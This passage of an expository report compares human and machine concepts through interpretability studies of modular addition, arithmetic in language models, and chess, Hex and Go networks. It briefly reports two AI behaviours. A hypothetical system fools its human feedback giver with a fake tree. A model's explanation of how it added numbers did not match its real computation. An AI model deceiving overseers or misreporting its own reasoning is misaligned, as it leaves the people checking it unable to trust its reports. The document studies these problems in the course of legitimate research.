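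Gao sees some room for hope. He credits the researcher Collin Burns with the argument that a list of correct answers to questions beyond human ability, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, would be enough to distinguish truth from what people believe. Nobody has such a list, but it wouldn't need to be very long, so the concept of truth can't be hopelessly complex. Gao answers that a short description can hide an enormous amount of computation. He puts more weight on the possibility that "is a tree" is useful to the machine, or maps easily onto concepts that are, much as Wentworth's hypothesis predicts. Even so, he expects the machine's concepts to move further from human ones as it becomes more capable.

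One reader thought the problem would go away once systems learn from people's feedback in the real world, since a system that must please someone who wants a tree cut down has to connect the word "tree" with actual trees. Gao replied that the person giving feedback can still be fooled, for instance by a system that replaces the tree with a papier-mâché one. Another reader suggested that the fallible human concept might be good enough for modest purposes. Gao found this plausible, but his worry is about systems far beyond human ability.

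It is easier to tell whether a network has refined a human concept or copied it in chess than in language. AlphaZero never had to predict people, so it had no reason to learn which kings look unsafe to them, and human players' labels therefore have no exact match inside the network. Chess games also have results, so researchers can collect positions where strong players misjudged the king's safety and check whether a direction in the network matches the players' judgements or the results. A language model learns from what people wrote and probably needs a model of human judgement. A close match between one of its concepts and human labels is weak evidence of refinement, because an exact copy of people's judgements, including their mistakes, would match the labels even better.

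## Small networks whose arithmetic is fully understood

It is hard to say how a network's concept of king safety in chess differs from the human one, because nobody can write down the correct concept. Arithmetic is easier to study, because people can write out their own method in a few lines. For some small networks, researchers have written out the network's method too.

The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. With a number p in place of 12, the task is to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after dividing by p. A person would add them in columns, carry where necessary, and subtract p if the total was p or more.

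### Addition by turning around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this for p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 6 comes after 5, and gave a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It soon memorised the training pairs but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all of the others right, a sudden improvement that researchers call grokking. Memorised pairs can't provide answers to new ones, so the network must have had a general method, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from its weights.

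The network places the numbers around a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers follow each other around the circle in order. With k = 2, each step is twice as long, so they go around twice. The network stores the position of a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and that of b in the same way. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

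- cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
- sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The result is the point reached by turning through both angles. The network needs no separate step for subtracting p, because a full turn returns to the start. It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct and smaller otherwise. It computes this score for several frequencies w and adds the results.

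Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The total is 9, so the correct answer is 2.

| Candidate c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer, 2, scores 1, and the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. The wrong answers are further from 2 on the second circle, so adding k = 2 lowers their scores to 0.40 while raising the correct answer's score to 2.

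The second frequency matters much more when p is large. With p = 113 and only one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could put the wrong answer ahead. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

### Checks on the explanation

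Column addition gives the same answers as this formula, so correct answers don't show which of the two the network uses. To look for the formula inside the network, Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that represent the input numbers. Only six frequencies had any real strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity.

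They also removed frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five made the network's error much larger, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. They then replaced the network's scores with the formula's, using one fitted weight for each frequency. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores, and its error was about a fifth of the network's. The network therefore runs a slightly noisy version of the formula, and the people who wrote the formula down have a sharper version of the concept than the network does.

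They used the same tools to follow the method through training. The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes, then gradually built the circular method until about pass 9,400, while its error on unseen pairs barely changed. Accuracy on those pairs jumped only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the remaining memorised answers. So for thousands of passes, the network was developing a general concept of addition that testing its answers would not have revealed.

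Later work has found the method in other small networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) trained networks whose weights can take only two or three values. These networks tended to learn similar Fourier methods, but added noise made them harder to read. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small transformer that adds both constants and variables. When run on its own, the part the paper identified as the adder gave the correct answer for 99.94% of pairs of constants.

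Researchers are less certain how such networks combine a and b. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that there are two methods, the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock, which is the method Nanda and colleagues described, multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. The Pizza only adds them, like two arrows laid end to end. The resulting arrow points halfway between the two, so its direction gives half of a + b, but its length depends on how far apart a and b are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the length is 1.80 for 5 and 4 but only 0.45 for 5 and 2, which lie almost opposite each other. A second frequency helps because with k = 2 the length for 5 and 2 is 1.80.

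In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there are two methods. They downloaded trained networks of both types from Zhong's team and examined the inputs to the neurons of a single frequency. Both types showed the flat disc that comes from adding arrows. In both, the neurons were most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong's team had treated as the mark of the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) point out that Nanda and colleagues never isolated the trigonometric multiplication in the network. "Fully understood" therefore fits the circles and the final scoring better than the step between them.

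The dispute is partly about when two methods count as the same. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose treating two interpretations as equivalent if all the ways of implementing them are equivalent. The difference between Clock and Pizza matters little for comparing human and machine concepts, since people use neither method to add on paper.

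The form of the input probably matters more. A network that receives each number as one of 113 arbitrary symbols has no digits to carry. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on ordinary addition of numbers written in digits, and it split the task into parallel streams, one for each digit. This is much closer to the schoolbook method, although people work through the columns one at a time. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, later copied a six-digit adder of this kind into a larger network, then trained that network mainly on subtraction. It used the copied parts for both operations. The notation people choose can therefore affect whether a network learns familiar concepts, even when the mathematical task is nearly the same.

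### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add from text, where numbers usually appear in decimal notation. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three mid-sized models add two numbers below 100. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%. All three models represent a number by its position on several circles and along a straight line, a shape the paper calls a helix. The positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers.

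These circles are closer to human concepts than the circles in the network that adds modulo 113. A number's position on the circle with period 2 shows whether it is odd or even, and its position on the circle with period 10 gives its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe decimal digits as a helix with periods of 10, 100 and so on.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activations for that number with the ones the helix predicts for the right number. At the most responsive layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial fitted in place of the helix. A generic summary of the activations worked better than the helix on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models' concept of number probably includes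 more than the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a helix for a + b forms in the middle layers of GPT-J, but they couldn't determine exactly how. They also mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which language models add using a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

Language models also represent months and weekdays as circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. Based on the small networks, one might have expected it to turn halfway around a circle of 12 instead. When the researchers moved the relevant activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum, Llama's output tended to be 14. Questions whose answer was March produced 3 or 15, depending on the total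 before conversion. None of these transfers made Llama more likely to name a month.

Feucht and colleagues traced most of the addition in one layer to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching these off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle. Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even, and without them Llama gave more probability to numbers next to the correct answer. The small circles therefore distinguish the correct answer from nearby numbers, as k = 2 does in the example with p = 7. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model. They had to magnify the circles to ten times their natural size to change its answers reliably, so other parts of the model probably contribute to the addition.

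*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general circuit like this is a reason to trust the model on new cases, as long as the circuit keeps controlling the output. Llama's calendar errors show why that condition matters. When Llama gave the wrong answer to questions such as which month comes twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues could still recover the correct total in 63% of their interventions. In those cases, Llama had added correctly but then converted the total to the wrong month.

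Anthropic's researchers found another mixture of familiar and unfamiliar steps when they traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). One path estimates the total at roughly 92. A parallel path computes the last digit exactly, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The model gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. People also estimate totals and know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15, but on paper they get the tens digit by carrying. In this report's terms, the model's method looks like a recombined concept.

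The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The feature is therefore a reusable distinction, not just part of a memorised answer to one sum.

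When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, including carrying the 1, but they found that it had used the same two paths as before. They say the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data, while it learns to add through a separate process that adjusts its internal circuits. Someone who relied on the model's own account would have had convincing but false evidence that it uses a human concept.

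Their tracing method works on a more interpretable substitute for the model, built from a transcoder with 30 million features, and gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two paths may partly overlap with Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, since the last digit is a position on the helix's circle of 10 and the rough size could come from its straight line. Nobody has shown this for a single model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

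### Unfamiliar and hard to state

The network that adds modulo 113 shows that a machine's concepts need not be sharper versions of ours. Addition has no unclear cases where the network could answer better than a person, so the difference is in the steps. A person adds digits, carries, and checks whether the total has reached 113, while the network uses positions on circles, which aren't more accurate versions of carries.

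Yet the whole method fits in one line: the answer is the c for which the sum of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) over the five frequencies k is largest. So a concept can be easy to state without being a sharper version of a human one. Someone with a calculator could use this formula to predict the network's answers, or even to do addition, though they would have no reason to prefer it to ordinary addition with carrying. Finding the method was much harder than stating it, and Nanda and colleagues report that it took significant manual effort.

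Whether a concept is unfamiliar depends on the observer, as with the dog-breed features that were new to Olah. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the Llama study by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, says that the circles may seem alien but are a common mathematical technique. How hard a concept is to state depends instead on the length of its shortest accurate description. Olah expects strong models to have crisp but alien concepts, and a mathematician might need only a minute to explain such a concept. By contrast, the king-safety concept with forty details has a familiar subject but is very hard to state.

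The example shows only that such concepts are possible, and it comes from favourable conditions. None of these networks is superhuman in a rich domain, and the language models all add less reliably than a pocket calculator. People also already knew the mathematics, so Nanda and colleagues could apply a Fourier transform to the weights and recognise the method from a few clean waves. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had yet worked out, the same search might have found no clear pattern.

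Modular addition is also unusually regular, since moving every number one place around the circle leaves the structure of the problem unchanged. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to this task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for some other modular operations because there is no known formula of this kind to compare a network with. Chess is less regular, because the board has edges and the pieces move in different ways, so there is little reason to expect a short formula for king safety.

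## Looking for known human concepts inside chess and Go networks

Chess programmers have written many approximate definitions of king safety, although nobody can write down the correct one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) recounts that Stockfish relied on hand-written terms such as king safety, mobility and threats from 2008 until 2020, when its developers made a neural network the main evaluation. Researchers can calculate these terms for any number of positions and look for the resulting values inside a network that never had access to the code.

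### How a probing study works

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues treat a concept as any function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, one function returns 0 or 1 depending on whether the player to move has both bishops, and another returns Stockfish's mobility score. They used terms from Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, and wrote 116 more concepts themselves. They fed AlphaZero's network positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the activations after each of its 20 blocks of layers. For each concept and block, they trained a linear probe to predict the concept's value from the activations, using up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on others. They repeated this with copies of the network saved at different points in training to see when each concept became readable and in which blocks.

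For concepts with a numerical score, they report r², the share of the variation in the score that the probe predicts. For yes-or-no concepts they report accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gets zero.

A high probe score means little without a control. For example, the difference in the number of pawns is a simple sum over the squares of the board, so a linear probe can compute it exactly from the raw input. A perfect score at block 10 would therefore not be evidence that the network had learned the concept. McGrath and colleagues compare each result with a probe on the raw board and a probe on an untrained network with random weights. They need the second control because even a random network represents the board with many more numbers, which alone can make a concept easier to fit.

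If the probe does much better on the trained network than on either control, training has made the concept easier to read. Training can't have added any information, since Stockfish's king-safety score depends only on the position, which the network receives in full. A weighted sum of the input can't reproduce that score, but the trained network does enough of the calculation that a weighted sum of its activations comes close. A high probe score proves only this, since the network may ignore the information or use it in a way that no player would.

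### Human concepts in AlphaZero

For roughly the first 32,000 of a million training steps, many of the concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network. After that, the scores rose quickly from block to block and levelled off at around block 10. But whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move kept getting easier to read all the way through the network. McGrath and colleagues interpret this as a sign that later blocks compute some direct consequences of possible moves.

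AlphaZero learned without human games, so these results are good evidence that some chess concepts come from the game itself. But AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones. Stockfish's threats score became easier to read from the network as AlphaZero improved, then harder again. Stockfish's material score, which adds up the value of the pieces, became harder to read from the later blocks after about 100,000 training steps.

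McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme 0.05% of the probe's errors in predicting Stockfish's total score, about 15 positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures, because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs some ability to look ahead. Because of this difference, the two programs could score these positions differently even if they shared the same concept of a good position.

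To find out which human concepts matter to AlphaZero's evaluations, McGrath and colleagues tried to reproduce its value output from those concepts alone. They fitted tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b), where each c is a concept's score, each w is its weight, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to +1. When the only concepts were the differences between the players in the number of each type of piece, the weights approached the usual chess-book values after 128,000 training steps: 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero's concept of piece value is therefore nearly the same as the one beginners learn.

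Among six broader Stockfish terms, material and space (how much of the centre a side controls) had measurable weight by 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 and became important from about 32,000. The sixth term, imbalance, gives a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops. A probe could read it from the early blocks but not from the final one, and its weight soon returned to about zero. A researcher who probed only the early blocks might therefore have concluded that AlphaZero uses imbalance, when it apparently plays almost no part in the evaluation.

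These weights are still correlations. McGrath and colleagues didn't change any activations to see whether AlphaZero's choices would change. They also studied the network without its search and, as Schut and colleagues point out, mostly looked for concepts that people already had.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reviewed games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before he saw the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth, and that this was fixed by step 32,000. He saw king safety as the main improvement by step 64,000. By step 128,000, he thought AlphaZero was much better at telling which attacks would succeed, so it could accept a sacrificed piece, defend, and win with the extra material. This last improvement looks very much like a human concept getting sharper,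 though it could also come from more accurate calculation, since Kramnik was judging only how AlphaZero played.

AlphaZero also learned by a different route from humans. Its range of first moves narrowed during training, while the range in recorded human play widened over time. AlphaZero began by giving all 20 possible first moves about the same probability, and by the end its preferences were as varied as a choice among about seven equally likely moves. Early human players nearly always moved the king's pawn, and the alternatives took centuries to become popular. Separate training runs of AlphaZero can also end with quite different preferences. In a well-known position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two runs gave the Berlin defence about 90% probability and two gave it less than 8%. This doesn't have to mean that the runs had different concepts, because many experts today consider the Berlin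 and its main rival equally good.

### King safety in Stockfish's network

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compares the neural network in Stockfish 14.1 with the hand-written evaluation still in the same program. The network is small and shallow, and switching to this type of evaluation immediately made Stockfish about 80 Elo points stronger.

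Agreement between human concepts and Stockfish 14.1's network is weaker evidence of convergence than agreement between human concepts and AlphaZero. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that the network introduced in Stockfish 12 learned to predict the score that the old hand-written evaluation would give after a moderately deep search. If version 14.1 kept some of this training, its network may have inherited human concepts from the programmers.

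Even so, the agreement was limited. The network's piece values were close to the usual ones, but Pálsson and Björnsson report that a weighted sum of all 13 hand-written terms explained less than half of the variation in its evaluations. (Their breakdown of each term's contribution adds up to about 75%, so the exact figure is unclear.) Compared with the old evaluation, the network depended less on material and more on passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop, and on whether an advantage can be converted into a win. This part looks like a recombination of familiar concepts with new weights.

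King safety is the most promising candidate for a refined concept. It accounted for 8.6% of the variation in the old hand-written evaluation but only 1.9% in the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson examined positions in which one evaluation clearly favoured White and the other clearly favoured Black. The hand-written evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could immediately attack the king, while the network's evaluation was more realistic about whether the attack would achieve anything. They conclude that the network has apparently found a better way to evaluate king safety.

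They may well be right, but they never located the network's concept of king safety. They compared the network's evaluation of the whole position, and a program that is better at judging who will win will also be better at judging attacks, whether or not it has a separate variable for the king. Probing helped little, because the network's version of king safety agreed poorly with the hand-written one. The network may have a sharper version or something quite different, or, being small, it may compress its information too much for a linear probe to separate.

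The comparison also depends on treating Stockfish's code as the human concept. A grandmaster would disagree with the code in many positions, probably including some that Pálsson and Björnsson picked out. When a network departs from the code, it may be getting closer to strong players' judgment.

### Hex and Go

Hex is a simpler board game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed a program trained by AlphaZero's method on a 9×9 board. They used nine patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them, so that if the opponent fills one, the player can connect the pieces through the other.

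As a control, they shuffled the board by moving every cell to a random new place, using the same rearrangement for every position. The shuffled boards therefore contained all the original information but none of the patterns that matter in Hex. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on shuffled boards from its accuracy on real ones. The results justified this control, because probes found some patterns near the edge of the board very easily but did nearly as well on shuffled boards, perhaps because such patterns can occur in only a few places.

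Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program uses the patterns. They set up positions that it could win only by responding correctly, for instance by completing a bridge after the opponent had blocked one side. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win. It began to improve on these tests before the patterns became easier for probes to detect in the network. The search seems to have found the patterns first, and the network to have learned them by imitating the search. A probe of the network can therefore miss a concept that already affects how the whole program plays.

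The program did worse with dead cells. A cell is dead if neither player can change the result by filling it. The concept is exact, and people can prove that it holds in particular patterns. A player should never waste a move on a dead cell, but at the end of training the program still did so in a quarter of the tests, and the probes detected the concept less well than most others. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no reason to avoid a wasted move when it is winning anyway. Self-play sharpens distinctions that affect the result, but people also care about some that don't, so the human concept of a dead cell is sharper than the program's even though the program plays very well.

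There is less evidence of this kind for Go. McGrath and colleagues mention a study that looked for concepts taken from people's written comments on games, and Lovering and colleagues consider its results broadly in line with theirs. They also cite how Go programs play. During self-play training, AlphaZero's Go predecessor adopted common human corner sequences and later dropped them, presumably for better ones. ELF OpenGo, an open-source program, only partly mastered ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Beginners learn ladders early, so a very strong program can have a worse version of a basic human concept.

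### Does skill make a network's concepts alien?

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reach a much less favorable conclusion about human concepts. They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at about 2750 Elo without search, which is grandmaster level but not above the best humans. Their labels came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 chess positions that experts sorted by theme. The researchers used six of these themes, including knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a pawn protects the knight.

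They also tested whether the concepts could still be detected in unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, so memorised openings are useless. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each theme. The table gives the accuracy of the best of three kinds of probe, trained on standard chess and tested on both standard chess and Chess960.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
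|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |

Accuracy also fell with depth, from about 85% in the early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that a network's thinking becomes less human as it gets better at chess.

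But Lomasov and colleagues compared different layers of one network. Layers 2 and 15 both contribute to every move, so comparing them doesn't compare a weaker player with a stronger one. Testing whether skill makes concepts alien requires applying the same probes to weaker and stronger networks. McGrath and colleagues came closest to this with a series of snapshots from AlphaZero's training, in which most concepts became more readable as it got stronger. Threats and, in the later blocks, material were exceptions, and they support Lomasov and colleagues' conclusion better than the decline between layers does.

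The decline may have a more ordinary cause. The transformer receives the position as text, followed by a move, and two of the three kinds of probe read only the activations for the move that the network chose. In an early layer, these activations probably encode mostly the move itself. Two of the six themes are about advancing particular pawns, so a chosen move from f4 to f5 gives the probe a strong hint about the theme, whether or not the network represents the concept. By layer 15, the same activations may mostly encode how good the move is, because the network no longer needs the details that identified the theme. A probe given only the move would show how much of the early accuracy comes from this hint. Lomasov and colleagues don't report this control, or one using the raw board or an untrained network.

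Their third kind of probe uses the whole sequence, but it first takes a weighted sum of the activations, with one weight for each of the 79 pieces of text. This mixes information about different squares, and the probe's accuracy on standard chess was only 57% to 67%. Its results therefore don't rule out that the concepts are still present elsewhere in the late layers.

Results from Hex give some support to this explanation. Lovering and colleagues tested each pattern in two settings, one in which using it would win at once and one in which it would only help later. The pattern was easiest to detect in the final layers when it would win at once, and in the middle layers when it would help later. One of their two conjectures is that the network selects its move in the final layers. If so, a long-term concept such as control of the centre should become harder to detect near the output of any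 chess network, including one that plays much like a human.

The Chess960 results are more convincing, because accuracy fell for every concept with every kind of probe. The falls range from 1.5 to 11.7 points, though the paper describes them as 10–20%. Each test used 40 positions with the concept and 40 without it, so a score of 72% has a standard error of about five points. A probe also learns incidental features of its training positions, so it would probably lose some accuracy on unfamiliar ones even if the network's concept carried over perfectly. The network also plays Chess960 at close to amateur level. Its concepts may be fragile there, but that would be evidence about a network outside the domain in which it is strong.

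### Telling a refined concept from a correlated one

None of these studies reports a score that would identify a refined concept, and a probe's accuracy couldn't do so even with perfect controls. In an invented example, the real danger to the king has a variance of 0.8 across positions, and players' ratings equal that danger plus unrelated errors with a variance of 0.2. Network A has a variable that equals the real danger, while Network B has one that equals the players' ratings plus noise with a variance of 0.25.

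| | r² with the players' ratings | r² with the real danger |
|---|---|---|
| Network A's variable | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Network B's variable | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Players' ratings | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Both networks get the same score when researchers compare them with the ratings, although A's concept is better than the players' and B's is worse.

The difference appears only when the network and the players disagree, so a study of refinement should examine those positions. It could train the probe only on positions on which strong players agree unanimously, because those labels contain few mistakes. It could then compare the probe's answers with the players' verdicts on new clear cases and with the results of the games on disputed ones.

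The probe might be detecting the network's general estimate of who is winning rather than king safety. To check, the study could compare only positions that the network's value output rates as equal, some with a safe king and some without. If the probe can no longer tell them apart, it was detecting the evaluation. If it still can, the study could test whether the network uses this information by shifting the activations along the probe's direction. If the network does use it, the shift should make it more inclined to defend its king without making it misjudge the value of a rook.

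*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* takes the moves that each layer of Leela's network would favour and calculates how they would change Stockfish 8's scores for king safety, mobility and other features. Measuring what these moves achieve comes closer to testing whether the network uses a concept than checking whether the concept can be read from its layers. But good moves often make the king safer whatever the reason for playing them, so a higher king safety score doesn't show that a layer favoured the moves for that reason.

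A probe also tests only for concepts that someone has labeled. McGrath and colleagues found that their probes' scores mostly stopped rising halfway through AlphaZero's network, and inferred that the later blocks either select moves or compute things that weren't on their list of concepts. When they split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, most of the patterns in the later blocks remained unexplained.

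## Features found in a chess network without human labels

A probe misses the patterns that McGrath and colleagues could not explain, because nobody can label positions for a concept that players don't have. A sparse dictionary needs no labels, so its features can match a human concept, part of one, or nothing that players have a word for.

### Splitting Leela's network

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin and colleagues apply dictionaries to BT4, a recent network from Leela Chess Zero. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles. It has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately.

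Each MLP has its own trained transcoder with 16,384 features. The transcoder keeps only the 30 largest feature activations on each square and sets the rest to zero.

For the attention parts, they train the same number of sparse attention units, again with 30 active on each square. A unit has a weight A_ij for how much square i draws on square j, and it takes a single number v_j from each square. Its activation on square i is the sum of A_ij·v_j over all squares j. Because this is a plain sum, a researcher can see which squares contributed. For instance, one unit is active on the squares a bishop controls, and the largest terms in its sum come from the bishop's square.

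To find which features cause a move, they use steering, which replaces the activations h at some layer with h + α·a·W, where a is a feature's activation, W is the direction in which the feature pushes the network, and α sets the strength. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. They then record how much the probability of a given move and the later features change, keep the features with the largest effects, and connect them into a diagram they call a reasoning pathway.

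The diagrams show a small part of the computation. A single position produces about 57,600 feature activations (30 active features on each of 64 squares in each of 30 dictionaries), and the main case study keeps the 200 that most influence a move. At least these are chosen for their effect rather than for how easily people can name them.

The dictionaries also don't reproduce the network exactly. Each one accounts for more than 60% of the variation in the output it reconstructs, with an average error of less than 30% of the output's size. The part a dictionary misses has no features to name. Lin and colleagues trained the dictionaries on about 12.5 million positions from human games, so distinctions that matter mostly in positions people rarely reach were unlikely to get a feature. Both problems make machine-only concepts harder to find than familiar ones.

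### Ratings and rules

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention units 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05. The players also rated transcoder features as more complex than neurons, at 2.25 against 1.45.

These scores are good evidence for the method but much weaker evidence that superhuman concepts are easy to interpret, because they compare two ways of dividing up the same network. To test that, the players would also have to score the features of a weaker network or concepts from a chess manual.

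Lin and colleagues also took a set of features they could interpret, wrote a rule for each one, and checked the rule against the feature's activations. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

| What the rule describes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
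| One of the player's own pawns | 100% | 100% |
| The square that the network's preferred move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square of the same colour as the one under the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| A square from which the player's queen or rook could give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| A square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
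| A skewer against the player's own rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |

The rules for pieces fit perfectly, so these concepts are shared in the plainest sense. The tactical rules fit less well. In a skewer, an attack forces one piece to move and exposes another behind it. The feature in the last row responds to checks that force the king to move, so that the player loses a rook or queen. For every 1,000 skewers that satisfy the rule, the feature is active on 116, and also on about 46 squares that don't satisfy it.

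### Why the skewer feature misses most skewers

Lin and colleagues think the low recall probably comes from feature splitting, in which a dictionary uses several narrow features where people use one term. Splitting can reduce the number of active features needed to reproduce the network's activations. Suppose skewers along a rank and skewers along a diagonal have different consequences for the network. With a separate feature for each kind, only one needs to be active, while a general skewer feature would need a second feature for the direction. Lin and colleagues also mention absorption, a related effect in which a broad feature does not activate on cases that a narrower one already covers.

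Low recall alone doesn't show that the network has refined a human concept by splitting it into finer ones. The feature for squares of the king's colour has even lower recall than the skewer feature, yet a square's colour has no unclear cases that a network could settle better than a beginner.

The skewer feature can't be a refined version of the whole human concept either, because many of the 884 skewers it misses must be obvious to any club player. A sharper concept might exclude skewers that don't work, for instance because the player in check can capture the checking piece, but nearly nine in ten would have to fail, which is hard to believe unless the written rule is very loose. The best candidate for a refined concept is therefore the whole group of features that respond to skewers.

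Several experiments could separate the explanations:

- **Dictionary size.** Researchers could train dictionaries with 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 features per layer, and several of the same size from different random starting points. If the skewers divide up differently each time, the division comes from the dictionary and says little about the network.
- **Poor description.** Someone could study the skewers the feature responds to alongside those it misses, write a better rule, and test it on new positions. If "skewer against an undefended rook" fits with high precision and recall, the feature has a short human description that the first rule missed.
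- **Refinement.** A deep search could establish which skewers really cost the player a rook or queen. If the group of features predicts these losses better than the written rule does, matches strong players on the obvious cases, and leaves the rule with little to add, the network has a sharper concept of a skewer.

The feature's false positives would also help show what it tracks. If most of the 46 extra squares come from positions where a check wins the rook in a way the rule doesn't cover, the feature may be tracking the loss of the rook, most often to a skewer.

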